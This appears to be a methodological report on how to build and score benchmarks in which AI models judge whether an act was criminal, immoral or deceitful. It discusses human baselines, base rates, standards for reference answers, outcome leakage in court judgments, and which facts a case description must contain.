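# Human performance baselines and information sufficiency in evaluating AI judgements of wrongdoing

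## What these benchmarks ask, and what human results are for

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers on which researchers score an AI model. Some benchmarks concern wrongdoing. The model reads about something a person did or said and has to decide whether it was criminal, immoral, or done in bad faith. Interest in these benchmarks is practical, since language models already moderate content and researchers hope to use them to predict the outcome of criminal cases or to assess whether a suspect is telling the truth. Reports on such benchmarks sometimes compare the model's score with a score that people achieved, and the main conclusion then tends to depend on that comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed language-model benchmark papers on all subjects and found that 146 presented a human comparison and 305 did not.

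In this report, a *case description* is the text, image or video that a judge (a person or a model) sees about one action. The *reference answer* is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct for that case. An *annotator* is a person who labels cases, usually to produce or check reference answers. A *user study* is an experiment in which recruited people do the benchmark's own task, and a *human baseline* is the measured score of a stated group of people on that task under stated conditions. The group and conditions need to be stated because law students with an hour per case and online volunteers with thirty seconds will produce different baselines for the same benchmark.

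### Three tasks that look like one

Take an invented case. A man leaves a restaurant wearing a coat that belongs to another guest.

In a legal benchmark, the judge would read this description alongside the text of a theft statute and decide whether the man committed theft. The answer depends on the statute and on facts about the man's state of mind, which the description may or may not include. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a real benchmark of this type, PDP-Bench, built from 4,630 decisions by Chinese prosecutors. The model has to pick one of four outcomes: prosecution, insufficient evidence, no criminal liability, or a crime that the prosecutor excuses from punishment. The reference answer is the prosecutor's decision.

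Now suppose the man notices the mistake at home and keeps the coat because its owner looked rich. No statute settles whether that was morally wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked human annotators and models 500 questions about everyday morality, and told them to judge ethics rather than legality and to add no facts of their own. They use the annotators' majority answer as a point of comparison and explicitly decline to call it moral truth.

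The restaurant then telephones, and the man says he brought no coat home that night. Whether he is being deceitful depends on what he knew when he said it. If he has forgotten that he did, his statement is false but honest. Benchmarks of this third type look for lies or other signs of bad intent, such as shifting blame onto an innocent person. The user study in *PRISON* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), examined in full later, is of this type.

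The three answers can easily differ for the same act. Driving slightly over the limit on an empty road is an offence that few people would call immoral. Breaking a promise to a sick friend may be wrong without being criminal. A lie that protects a surprise party is deceit, but most people would see nothing bad in it. Researchers often don't make clear which question they are studying. Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023), in *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define the moral terms they used. A model that answers "yes, he did wrong" about the coat may be right on one of the three questions and wrong on another, so a score that mixes them is hard to interpret.

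The tasks also differ in where a reference answer can come from. For crime, it can come from an official decision or a legal analysis. For moral wrongness, it can come from people's judgements or from an ethical theory that somebody has to choose and defend. Deceit is in principle a matter of fact, since the speaker either believed the statement or did not, but researchers seldom know which. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies in text, and only 36 (12.46%) used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

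### Base rate and chance level

Every score on these tasks should appear beside the *base rate* (the share of cases whose reference answer is "wrongdoing") and the *chance level* (the average score a judge would get by guessing without reading the cases).

People often quote 50% as the chance level for a yes-or-no question. That is correct for one kind of guesser only. Let *b* be the base rate, and suppose a guesser answers "wrongdoing" with probability *q*, whatever the case. The expected accuracy is

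*qb* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

A guesser who flips a fair coin has *q* equal to one half and scores 50% at any base rate. A guesser who always says "wrongdoing" has *q* equal to 1 and scores *b*. So if 90% of the cases are wrongdoing, a guesser who hasn't read any of them scores 50% by flipping a coin, 90% by always saying "wrongdoing", and 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, by saying it at random nine times out of ten.

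Published lie detectors have this problem. Loconte and colleagues estimate an average accuracy of 74.4% on sets with equal numbers of true and false statements, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. For sets in which one answer is correct 90% of the time, their estimate is 83.6%. That is lower than the 90% scored by always giving the more common answer, and only slightly higher than the 82% from the formula.

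Criminal trials are even more lopsided. Lu and colleagues report that Chinese courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of publicly prosecuted defendants since 2010, so a judge who always answered "guilty" would be right in more than 99.9% of those trials. Such a judge would be wrong only about innocent defendants. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) collected 3,412 South Korean judgments that ended in acquittal and used them to test an earlier method that had done well on the data its developers trained it for. It returned "guilty" for 82.93% of these defendants. Jeong and Lee attribute this kind of bias partly to training data in which nearly everyone is guilty and partly to case descriptions that tell the facts from the prosecution's side.

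### Four uses of human results

People can contribute to a benchmark in four ways, and papers do not always make clear which one produced a given human result.

Human judgements can supply the reference answers. Machidon and colleagues had three annotators label each item and used the majority label. This is riskier in lie detection, where 75 of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed used reference answers inferred from indirect signs, in some cases the opinions of crowd workers or research assistants.

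People can check reference answers that came from another source. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o label their data and two trained people review 20% of the labels. Lu and colleagues had legal experts review the cases that an automatic screen had flagged.

Human results can also show that the task can be done. If a few experienced lawyers, working separately and using only the case descriptions, match the reference answers far more often than guessing would, the descriptions evidently contain enough information to reach those answers. Showing this takes a series of cases, because a guess on any single yes-or-no case is right half the time. Poor human results, however, don't show that the information is missing. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) cites a 2006 result by Bond and DePaulo that people detect lies with about 54% accuracy, while the software in the review by Loconte and colleagues averages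 74.4%. The two figures come from different materials, so the comparison is inexact, but it is fair evidence that some statements carry signs of deceit that most people miss.

Finally, human results can serve as a baseline, a score to compare with the model's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with people, calls for giving both sides the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools, and for defining the human population. It uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits general cognitive tests but would be an odd choice for a benchmark of criminal law. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, lists the details readers need to interpret a human baseline, including the number of participants,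 their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any difference between their test and the model's. Without such details, "human-level" means little because, as *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out, the claim depends on the benchmark and on who was in the sample.

Human results collected for one of these purposes mostly don't work for another. The clearest example is scoring annotators against reference answers that they helped supply. Suppose three annotators label yes-or-no cases by tossing coins, and the majority vote becomes the reference answer. An annotator disagrees with the majority only when the other two both vote the opposite way, which has a probability of one quarter. Each annotator therefore scores 75% on average, rather than the 50% expected by chance, because their own vote helped determine the reference answer.

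The same mistake is possible with sound data. In the study by Machidon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agree 88.1% of the time, and the three strongest models match the human majority between 88.3% and 88.9% of the time. The first figure compares one person with another and the second compares a model with a majority of people, so their similarity doesn't show that models perform as well as people. The pairwise figure implies that annotators match the majority roughly 94% of the time (for three annotators and two possible labels), which is higher than the models' rates, but that majority includes the annotators' own votes. Neither 88.1% nor 94% is a human baseline, which would require new participants who had no part in making the reference answers.

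Checkers are no better as a baseline, because they usually see more than the model saw. The legal experts who worked on PDP-Bench compared case facts with the prosecutors' conclusions, so we can't tell how often they would have reached those conclusions unaided. When researchers want to show that a task is possible, they deliberately choose people who are better than typical, so their scores are a poor guide to ordinary performance. Participants in a baseline study, in turn, are a poor source of reference answers wherever people are bad at the task. If people who are right 54% of the time labelled a set of statements as true or false, a flawless lie detector would agree with their labels only 54% of the time and look nearly useless.

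### Why a low score is ambiguous

Suppose a model scores 75% on a hundred yes-or-no cases like that of the coat. The model may be weak, having misjudged 25 clear cases whose reference answers are right. Or it may have judged every case correctly, and 25 of the reference answers are wrong. Or 50 of the descriptions may leave out the deciding fact, such as whether the man believed the coat was his, so the model could only guess on those and got about half of them right, along with all of the other 50. Each of these situations, or a mixture of them, could produce the same score.

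Wrong reference answers can account for many apparent failures. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine answers that six physics benchmarks had marked as incorrect. On three of the benchmarks, the physicists found the model wrong in only 4 of 152 cases. In the rest, the question or the reference answer was at fault, or the scoring program had rejected a correct answer, which affects the score in the same way as a wrong reference. The audit covered only questions on which every attempt by one strong model had failed, so the proportion does not carry over to the benchmarks as a whole. Physics is also very different from criminal law, but experts can settle most disputes in physics by calculation, so reference answers about guilt or bad intent are unlikely to be more accurate.

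Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to a case. In one of them, PolicyGuardBench, the model decides whether a recorded series of actions violated a policy. Among its 11,545 test records, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups, 143 records in all, in which the visible text was identical but the reference answers conflicted. Any judge who gives the same answer to the same text will be marked wrong on at least 61 of these records, however capable the judge is. The conflicts alone don't show whether the text left out something that distinguished the cases or whether somebody mislabelled them. Xiao and Cai call a decision *underdetermined* when the visible rules and facts leave its outcome open, and they stress that this is no reason to think the opposite of the reference answer is correct.

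A human baseline helps with this ambiguity, though less than people tend to assume. If participants who saw exactly what the model saw score 95% and the model scores 75%, missing facts and wrong reference answers can hardly explain most of the gap. The likely cause is the model or the way the researchers prompted it. But the participants and the annotators who wrote the reference answers may all have filled a gap in the description with the same assumption, for example that the man knew the coat was not his. The human score will then be high even though the description never contained the deciding fact. A high score therefore shows that people agree with the reference answers, without establishing that the facts in the description support them.

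A low human score is much harder to interpret. If people also get 75%, the reference answers may be wrong, necessary facts may be missing, or the task may be hard for people and models alike. The model would perform at human level in all three cases, but that would mean something different in each.

Because of this ambiguity, the first step is to set the standard that makes an answer correct. Without it, nobody can say that a reference answer is wrong or that a fact is missing. With it, one can work out which facts a case description must contain, test whether any are absent, and decide whether judges may answer "cannot tell". It makes sense to recruit people only after that, then score them on the same terms as the models and interpret how far annotators agree, which researchers mostly measure with a chance-corrected statistic called kappa. One can then try each step on a published case,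 the *PRISON* user study, before asking which claims about people and models such evidence can support.

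## Choosing the standard that makes an answer correct

A standard of correctness combines a rule with a set of facts to apply it to. For the man who left the restaurant in another guest's coat, the rule might be a theft statute or ordinary morality. The facts might be only those in the case description, or everything that happened, including what he was thinking.

Benchmark builders mostly take reference answers from lawyers who apply a statute, from courts, from a majority of lay people, from an observer who knows more than the judge being tested, or from another AI model. These sources can disagree about the man who kept the coat without any of them being mistaken. Lawyers might say the description doesn't establish theft, a court might have convicted him on evidence the description omits, and most lay people might think keeping the coat was wrong whatever the law says. Which answer counts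 as correct depends on what the benchmark's score is meant to measure.

### Lawyers applying a statute

Under this standard, "wrongdoing" is the correct answer if the facts in the description satisfy every element of a named offence, in a named jurisdiction, on a given date. Theft in England and Wales, for example, requires dishonesty and an intention to deprive the owner permanently. Both are part of the *mental element*, the state of mind that an offence requires. If the description states what the man knew and intended, a lawyer can answer without guessing. A critic can also challenge the answer by naming the element that the lawyer got wrong, which isn't possible when a majority vote decides the answer.

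Applying a legal standard takes lawyers' time. Ideally, at least two lawyers work separately and a third settles their disagreements. Even then, the method can fail. Words such as "dishonest" and "reasonable" require judgement, so competent lawyers may disagree about the same facts. Lawyers also fill gaps in a description with assumptions, as other people do. The law varies between countries, so the question "is this a crime?" does not set a legal standard unless the benchmark names a jurisdiction.

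Evaluators can save money by asking cheaper annotators about each element separately (did the coat belong to someone else, did he mean to keep it) and working out the verdict from their answers. In practice, this gives a different result from asking whether the man broke the rule, even for very simple rules, although logically the two should match.

### Asking about facts and asking about rules

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four short codes of conduct: a dress code, a school meal policy, an apartment building's rules for dogs, and guidelines for forum comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the building's rules, for instance, if it was large, was badly groomed or looked aggressive. For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 images or comments.

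One group of participants said whether each of the three features was present, without hearing about any rule. If a participant answered yes to at least one, the researchers counted that as a judgement of "violation". Another group read the code, said whether the image or comment violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. In each condition, twenty people labelled each item. The researchers recruited 3,373 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nobody could work in more than one condition for the same code.

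Participants who answered the feature questions gave answers that amounted to "violation" more often than participants who judged the rule. The difference averaged 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and up to 8 points for clothing and comments. Part of this might be arithmetic, since three questions give a careless participant three chances to create a violation. But people who judged the rule reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so arithmetic can't explain the whole difference.

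The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals, and for 63.3% of the meals whose feature labels were already contested (at least 20% disagreement). They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments, which is no more than one would expect by chance from a test with a 5% threshold. The evidence for a difference in the comments therefore comes from the average over all of them.

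Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. To test whether people who read the dress code judged "high skin exposure" differently because they were picturing an office, they had a third group answer the feature questions after hearing what setting the clothes, meals, dogs or comments were for. This group's labels still differed significantly from those of the people who judged the rule, and for meals and dogs the added context made no significant difference to the feature answers. Asking about "compliance" rather than "violation" didn't matter either, nor did the order in which people gave the verdict and the reasons. The researchers suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation is more likely to hurt somebody than a wrong description. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the direction of the result.

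The difference can reverse a benchmark's reference answers. Suppose 60% of annotators say that a dog is large, badly groomed or aggressive, but only 45% of those who read the code say that the dog breaks it. A majority vote gives "violation" for the feature question and "no violation" for the question about the code. A model that applied the code exactly as people do would be marked wrong if the reference answer came from the feature question. Balagopalan and colleagues found a similar effect in models trained on feature labels. Their image and text classifiers called too many things violations, and lost about as much accuracy as if 20 to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted.

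Researchers should ask annotators the question that their claim is about. To claim that a model judges violations as people do, they should show annotators the rule and ask whether the action breaks it, but to claim that a model can tell whether a fact is present, they should ask about the fact and leave the rule out. Participants in the user study and the models should get the same question as the annotators, and the researchers should publish its exact wording. Saving money is a poor reason to do otherwise, at least with lay annotators, because the whole experiment cost about $23,800 before tax, or roughly five cents for each person's answers about one item.

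The result doesn't show which question is right for a legal benchmark. A lawyer who works through the elements of an offence may be doing exactly what the law requires, even if a lay person who looked at the whole case would be more lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave this open, and point out that courts don't usually ask juries to report their factual findings before the verdict. They also cite an experiment by Simon and Mahan in which jurors convicted less often if they had first estimated the probability that the defendant had committed the act. So a legal benchmark should at least record whether its lawyers answered element by element or gave a verdict directly.

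The size of the gap for criminal cases is unknown. By design, the four codes included nothing that depends on a person's intent. The researchers also picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so close calls were probably more common than in everyday material.

### Court verdicts

Verdicts are easy to collect because courts publish thousands of decisions. If the verdict is the standard, the correct answer is what one court decided on the evidence before it, which may differ from what the defendant did. A criminal court acquits when the prosecution fails to prove its case, so an acquittal doesn't establish innocence. A conviction may rest on testimony that doesn't appear in any summary. Verdicts also bring back the base-rate problem because acquittals are so rare.

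A less visible problem is that researchers usually take case descriptions from the judgment, which a judge wrote after reaching the decision. The field of *legal judgment prediction* tries to forecast court outcomes by computer, and *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that many of its studies "predict" a verdict from a text that contains the verdict. This is a case of *leakage*, in which the input gives away the answer. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) cites Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 argument that relatively few studies in the field predict future judgments in the strict sense.

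A court judgment can still reveal the outcome after you delete the sentence that announces it. If the court convicts the man with the coat, its judgment will probably record that he knew whose coat it was, whereas if it acquits him, the judgment may record an honest mistake. A summary of "the facts" taken from either judgment therefore settles the point that the parties disputed.

Watson and colleagues measured the problem in decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. The claims are civil, but the judgments have the same structure. The case summaries came from the earlier *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), whose researchers had kept explicit information about outcomes out of the input. Human experts still found that the material for 289 of 1,128 test claims (25.6%) contained language that revealed the outcome. Typical examples in judgments are statements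 that a party "failed to establish" something or that the tribunal did "not accept" some evidence.

The models had to predict whether each claim would end in a win, a loss or some other outcome. Watson and colleagues scored them by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each outcome equal weight. Always answering "loss" would score about 0.22 on the dataset's overall mix of outcomes. The best model scored 0.62, while two law PhD students who specialised in employment law and saw the same short texts scored about 0.51. The researchers also trained a simple classifier whose only inputs were 200 three-word phrases that an AI model had marked as giveaways. It scored 0.56, higher than the law students.

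The list of phrases used in that comparison was rough. A law professor checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with the AI model's sorting on only 53% of them. The list treated "unauthorised deduction from" as a giveaway for a win, but the phrase begins the name of a common type of wage claim and could appear in a claim form before any hearing. Some of the 0.56 may therefore reflect real differences between types of claim. When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the original model, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. They conclude that useful signals remain after the giveaways are gone, but the list may have missed many giveaways that the model went on using.

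The tone of a case description can also reveal the outcome. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports a test of whether framing alone could predict who won civil cases. An AI model had first extracted only the events before the ruling, using instructions refined over six rounds. Predictions were measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen won case scores higher than a randomly chosen lost one, with 0.5 being chance. AUC was 0.66 to 0.72 for trials, where judges had written the facts after deciding, and 0.54 to 0.57 for early motions to dismiss, where the facts came from the plaintiff's own complaint. This difference is what one would expect if judges describe events with the outcome in mind, but authorship may not explain all of it, because trials and early motions involve different cases.

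How much this matters depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. If it tests whether a model can apply the law to settled facts, it can reasonably include a judge's findings, because someone has to settle the facts. It still has to leave out phrases such as "failed to establish", which reveal the judge's conclusion. If it tests whether a model can forecast verdicts, it has to leave out the findings as well, because nobody had them before the trial.

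The best remedy is to use documents written before the decision, such as claim forms or indictments. These are hard to get, and they can omit evidence that came up later. Watson and colleagues describe an earlier study of the European Court of Human Rights in which scores dropped after the researchers switched to such documents, and they note that missing information could explain part of the drop. Where only judgments are available, people should mark the descriptions that reveal the outcome, and researchers should report scores on the remaining cases separately. These steps don't help if the published judgment was in a model's training data, so researchers need to test for that separately.

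### A majority of lay people

Most benchmarks for moral questions use what people think as the standard for a correct answer. A well-known example is Moral Scenarios, a task in MMLU, which is a widely used set of multiple-choice tests for language models. Each question presents two short scenarios and asks in which of them the main character does something "clearly morally wrong, according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in one scenario and in the suburbs in the other, and only the suburban driving counts as wrong.

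This wording is better than a bare "is this wrong?" because it names a place and a date. It also turns the question into a factual one about public opinion, so a survey could in principle settle a disputed item. A model can answer correctly without holding any moral view if it knows what Americans thought in 2020. A high score is therefore evidence that the model knows a society's norms, but not that the norms are right or that the model would follow them.

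The word "clearly" also affects which answer is correct. An action that half the population condemns is not clearly wrong, so the correct answer is presumably "not wrong", the same as for an action that nobody minds. Someone who reads "not wrong" as approval will misread the benchmark. "Ordinary" might mean the view of most Americans, or a view so common that few would dispute it, and these differ on contested subjects.

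The date of the reference answers complicates a human baseline, because a person who takes the test in 2026 will tend to apply present standards. A person outside the United States has to guess at American standards. Participants may score badly because they belong to the wrong population. If the reference answers represent one group's opinions, the baseline should come from that group, or the instructions should state plainly that participants are predicting that group's answers.

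The task's creators also limited it to cases they considered unambiguous, but Ma and colleagues found that some scenarios are ambiguous. In one, the narrator reports having cut the hair of many of the children last week. This would be innocent if the narrator were a hairdresser but alarming if they were a stranger, and nothing in the scenario shows which. Each question pairs two scenarios and accepts only one combination of answers, so one ambiguous scenario leaves the whole question without a clear answer. If 5% of scenarios had no clear answer and were paired at random, nearly 10% of questions (1 − 0.95²) would contain at least one.

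Ma and colleagues raised the accuracy of Flan-PaLM, a Google model from 2022, from 57.1% to 66.2% by having it ask and answer "what if" questions about each scenario before choosing. They treat the gain as an improvement in moral reasoning. In the haircut scenario, however, part of the method was to supply a reason for cutting the hair and decide whether it was justified. A model that does this well may be good at guessing what the question's author had in mind, which is a different skill from moral reasoning.

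Lay majority judgements are cheap to collect, but they establish only what a group believes. The group can be wrong about the law, what a suspect intended and, on most ethical theories, morality. A majority label also doesn't show how much annotators disagreed, so a 51% majority and a unanimous vote produce the same reference answer.

### An observer with the full view

Researchers sometimes know more about a case than they show to the model. The *restricted view* is the case as the tested judge sees it, and the *full view* adds the hidden facts. The correct answer is then what an observer with the full view would say. *PRISON* takes its reference labels from the full view, as do Watson and colleagues. In the latter study, the expert who recorded the outcomes of the test claims read the entire judgment, while the models and law students saw only a brief description of the claim and a summary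 averaging about 80 tokens (words or parts of words).

This is the natural standard for deceit and hidden intent, because an observer who knows what the man remembered when the restaurant telephoned can say with confidence whether he lied. It is easy to apply to an invented case, where the writer decides what the man remembered and records it, but in a real case somebody has to investigate and may never find out what he remembered.

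Unlike labelling deceit, labelling wrongdoing requires a rule even when the observer knows every fact, so the benchmark also has to name a statute or a group's moral standards.

The main danger is that the deciding fact appears only in the full view. If the full view shows that the man remembered the coat, but the restricted view contains only his denial, a careful judge who sees the restricted view and declines to accuse him is marked wrong. Scoring judges against the full-view answer is fair only if the restricted view contains enough information to reach it, or if the benchmark openly measures how well judges guess under uncertainty.

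### Labels made by another AI model

An AI model can label thousands of cases in an afternoon for little money. If its labels serve as reference answers, "correct" means that the tested judge agrees with one model under one prompt. As with labels from people who are bad at a task, the judge loses points for being right where the labeller was wrong and gains points for making the same mistakes. Watson and colleagues limited this problem by using an AI model's labels only to train their classifiers (32,030 claims), while the human expert labelled all 1,128 test claims.

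When an evaluation uses AI labels, people usually check some of them, and what the check can show depends on which ones they choose. In *VirtualCrime*, for example, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play criminals in a text-based simulation, with tasks such as theft, kidnapping and prison breaks. One of their measures was "over-harm", meaning force or destruction beyond what the assigned crime requires. Theft, for instance, requires neither. The severity levels draw on the Model Penal Code, a model statute for US states, and on the scale American police use for levels of force, so the rule itself is explicit.

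A program that searched for keywords assigned the levels to each turn of the simulation. To test it, Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 label 1,198 turns and then read for themselves the 390 turns that the program had flagged. They report a *precision* of 94.2% per turn and a *recall* of 90.6%. Precision is the share of flagged turns that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of turns deserving a flag that got one. With *TP* for correct flags, *FP* for false alarms and *FN* for misses,

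precision = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), and recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*).

The precision figure rests on human judgement, because people read every flagged turn and could count the correct flags and the false alarms. The misses are all among the other 808 turns, which only Claude Opus 5 labelled, so the recall figure partly measures agreement between the keyword program and an AI model. *VirtualCrime* nevertheless describes both figures in its results table as agreement with manual judgement over 1,198 turns.

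A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If each flag counts as one turn, a precision of 94.2% means about 367 correct flags, and a recall of 90.6% then implies about 38 misses. If Claude Opus 5 overlooked another 38 misses among the remaining 770 turns (5%), the true recall would be 367 / (367 + 76), or about 83%, and the precision would not change. But if some of the 38 supposed misses were harmless turns that the AI model had mislabelled, the true recall would be higher than 90.6%.

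Other quantities can't be calculated for the same reason. The false-positive rate (the share of harmless turns that the program flags) requires a count of harmless turns, most of which no person read. The share of all turns that are truly harmful requires a count of the harmful turns that the program missed. Tang and colleagues also corrected the flags they disagreed with and found that no model's over-harm rate moved by more than 2.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that false alarms don't distort their results, but the correction covered only flagged turns, so it provides no evidence about missed violations.

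The remedy is to have people also read a random sample of unflagged cases, preferably without knowing which ones the program flagged. If they read *n* of these and find no violation, they can be 95% confident that the rate of misses is below about 3/*n*, since (1 − 3/*n*)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. Finding no violation in 100 of the 808 turns would put the upper limit at about 24 misses, and finding none in 300 would put it at about 8. When Watson and colleagues checked the giveaway phrases, a third of the 30 they sampled were ones the AI model had called harmless. That sample was too small for a precise estimate, but it could expose errors in both directions.

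### Matching the claim to the standard

The table is organized by the claim researchers want to make about a model. Researchers who want to make two of these claims need two sets of reference answers, even if the case descriptions are the same.

| Claim about the model | Source of reference answers | Question for every judge | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| It applies a given law correctly | Lawyers who see the same description and a named statute | "Do these facts satisfy every element of this offence?" | Jurisdiction and date; whether the description covers the mental element |
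| It forecasts court decisions | Verdicts, with descriptions written before the decision | "What will the court decide?" | Giveaway phrases and tone; whether the model has read the judgment |
| It judges rule-breaking as people do | Majority of a stated group who have read the rule | "Does this action break the rule?" | That nobody computed the labels from answers about separate features |
| It knows a society's moral standards | Survey of that society at a stated date | "Would most people there call this wrong?" | Whether participants belong to that society; how close the votes were |
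| It detects deceit or hidden intent | Observer with the full view, or verified facts | "Did the speaker believe this statement?" | Whether the restricted view contains enough to tell |
| It reproduces an AI labeller's decisions cheaply | The AI model's labels | The labeller's own prompt | Human reading of random samples, flagged and unflagged, before any claim about accuracy |

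## Which facts a case description must contain

The facts a case description must contain depend on the standard of correctness. Suppose a description says only that a man loads a neighbour's bicycle into a van at night. Many readers will suspect theft, but the description also fits a man taking the bicycle to a repair shop as a favour. To find out what is missing, an evaluator has to check the description against each requirement of the chosen law or moral standard.

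### The elements of an offence

A person commits an offence only if all of its *elements* are present. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026), which the UK's communications regulator wrote to help online platforms decide whether a post is illegal, lists three for all offences in UK criminal law: conduct, a state of mind, and any relevant defences, which must be absent. A case description should also include the circumstances that make the conduct unlawful, such as who owns an item and whether the owner consented. Lawyers mostly count these as part of the conduct, but they are easy to leave out.

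The bicycle sentence mainly describes the physical act. It also suggests that the neighbour owns the bicycle, though she may have sold it to the man that afternoon. It doesn't mention consent or what the man knew or wanted.

Ofcom lists four common types of mental element: intent, knowledge, dishonesty and recklessness (seeing a risk and going ahead anyway). Theft requires dishonesty, which Ofcom says is judged by asking what the person actually knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call his conduct dishonest. If the man misread a message and honestly thought his neighbour had asked him to collect the bicycle, he was not dishonest and so is not a thief, even though she never agreed.

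The benchmark has to name a jurisdiction because legal tests, such as the one for recklessness, can differ within the UK. For most of the offences that Ofcom covers, the test in England, Wales and Northern Ireland is whether the defendant recognised the risk, while Scottish law usually asks whether a reasonable person would have. Someone who carelessly missed an obvious risk can therefore be reckless in Scotland but not in England.

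Each row of the table adds one detail to the bicycle sentence and applies the English law of theft.

| Detail added | Is it theft? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour had asked him to take it for repair | No | She consented |
| She had sold it to him that afternoon | No | It was his bicycle |
| He wrongly but honestly thought she had asked him to take it | No | He was not dishonest |
| He meant to ride it that night and return it in the morning | No | He did not intend to deprive her permanently |
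| Someone had threatened to kill him unless he took it | Probably not | He may have the defence of duress |
| He knew she had not agreed, and he meant to sell it | Yes, unless he has a defence | The other elements are present |
| He cut the lock | Still open | She may have lost the key |
| The bicycle was old and cheap | Still open | Theft does not depend on value |

The man who plans to return the bicycle has not committed theft, but he has probably committed a crime, because the Theft Act 1968 has a separate, lesser offence of taking a pedal cycle without authority. If a benchmark doesn't name the offence, nobody can tell whether the correct answer is yes or no.

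The cut lock is evidence of theft but not an element of it, so it makes theft more likely without settling the matter. The same is true of "at night" in the original sentence, because theft under English law can happen at any time of day. The detail makes the description seem more complete than it is, and a reader who answers "theft" is probably relying on it.

### What a moral verdict depends on

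People judging whether someone acted wrongly commonly ask about his reasons, the alternatives he had, his relationship to those affected, and the consequences, though no statute lists the facts that matter for a moral verdict.

Perhaps the neighbour was drunk and about to ride along a main road, and the man put her bicycle in his van to stop her, meaning to return it in the morning. Most people would probably approve, though they might approve less if he could have offered her a lift. If they have borrowed each other's things for years, taking the bicycle without asking is a small liberty, but if he is a former partner whom she has told to stay away, it is alarming. If she lost her job because she needed the bicycle to get to work at five in the morning, some people will judge him more harshly, even though he could not have known.

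Moral theories disagree about which of these facts count. Someone who judges acts purely by their results needs to know about the lost job but not the motive, while someone who judges by intentions needs the reverse. Under a lay-majority standard, a fact matters if adding it changes what most people in the stated group say.

### Experiments that add context

Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* how easily context shifts a moral judgement. They used language models to write 578,000 short contexts that make 115,000 everyday actions more or less acceptable. Setting a fire, for example, is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. Human raters read a sample of 1,000 and found 85.9% of the contexts valid.

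The collection shows that there are many such contexts, but it doesn't measure how often one reverses a verdict, because a valid context might shift acceptability only slightly. It also shows that facts interact. For example, camping is an ordinary reason to light a fire, but not in a field of dry grass. A benchmark builder who checks missing facts one at a time can therefore overlook a combination that changes the answer.

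In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected verdicts on six actions, including stealing, lying out of self-interest and killing to protect someone. They wrote 50 versions of each action, and participants chose between blame, support and a neutral answer for each version. The study had 101 participants in six groups.

In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking toward his barn late at night. The most common verdict got 58.8% of the answers, 23.5% were neutral, and 17.6% took the opposite side. These percentages fit a group of only 17 people, so they are rough. Participants may have disagreed because they judged the morality of the same event differently, or because some pictured an armed burglar and others a lost hiker. The researchers' software tagged this scenario "Armed attacker", although the text doesn't mention the stranger having a weapon.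 The tag may refer to the farmer. If it refers to the stranger, the software added a detail that isn't in the text, much as a person might.

Morlat and colleagues also built a program that learned from the human verdicts which features of the context mattered for each action. On average, it matched the majority verdict in about 60% of cases. Language models that were only given a prompt matched it in about 30%, roughly the rate expected from random guessing among three answers. These were open models with at most 80 billion parameters, so their low score is weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The program's higher score is still evidence that context affects people's verdicts in a regular way.

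An experiment by Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, shows the size of the effect more clearly. They took 302 dilemmas, each with a choice between two actions, one of which breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill", and rewrote them in up to three ways. A *consequentialist* version spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent. An *emotional* version described the victims' suffering vividly. A *relational* version replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member.

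For the human comparison, 132 people answered 20 of the dilemmas, and nobody saw more than one version of the same dilemma. People chose the rule-breaking action more often in all three rewritten versions, by 12.2 percentage points in the relational version, 10.5 in the emotional and 8.3 in the consequentialist. Most of the shifts among the 22 language models were between 5 and 15 points, but their average shift was largest in the consequentialist version, where the human shift was smallest.

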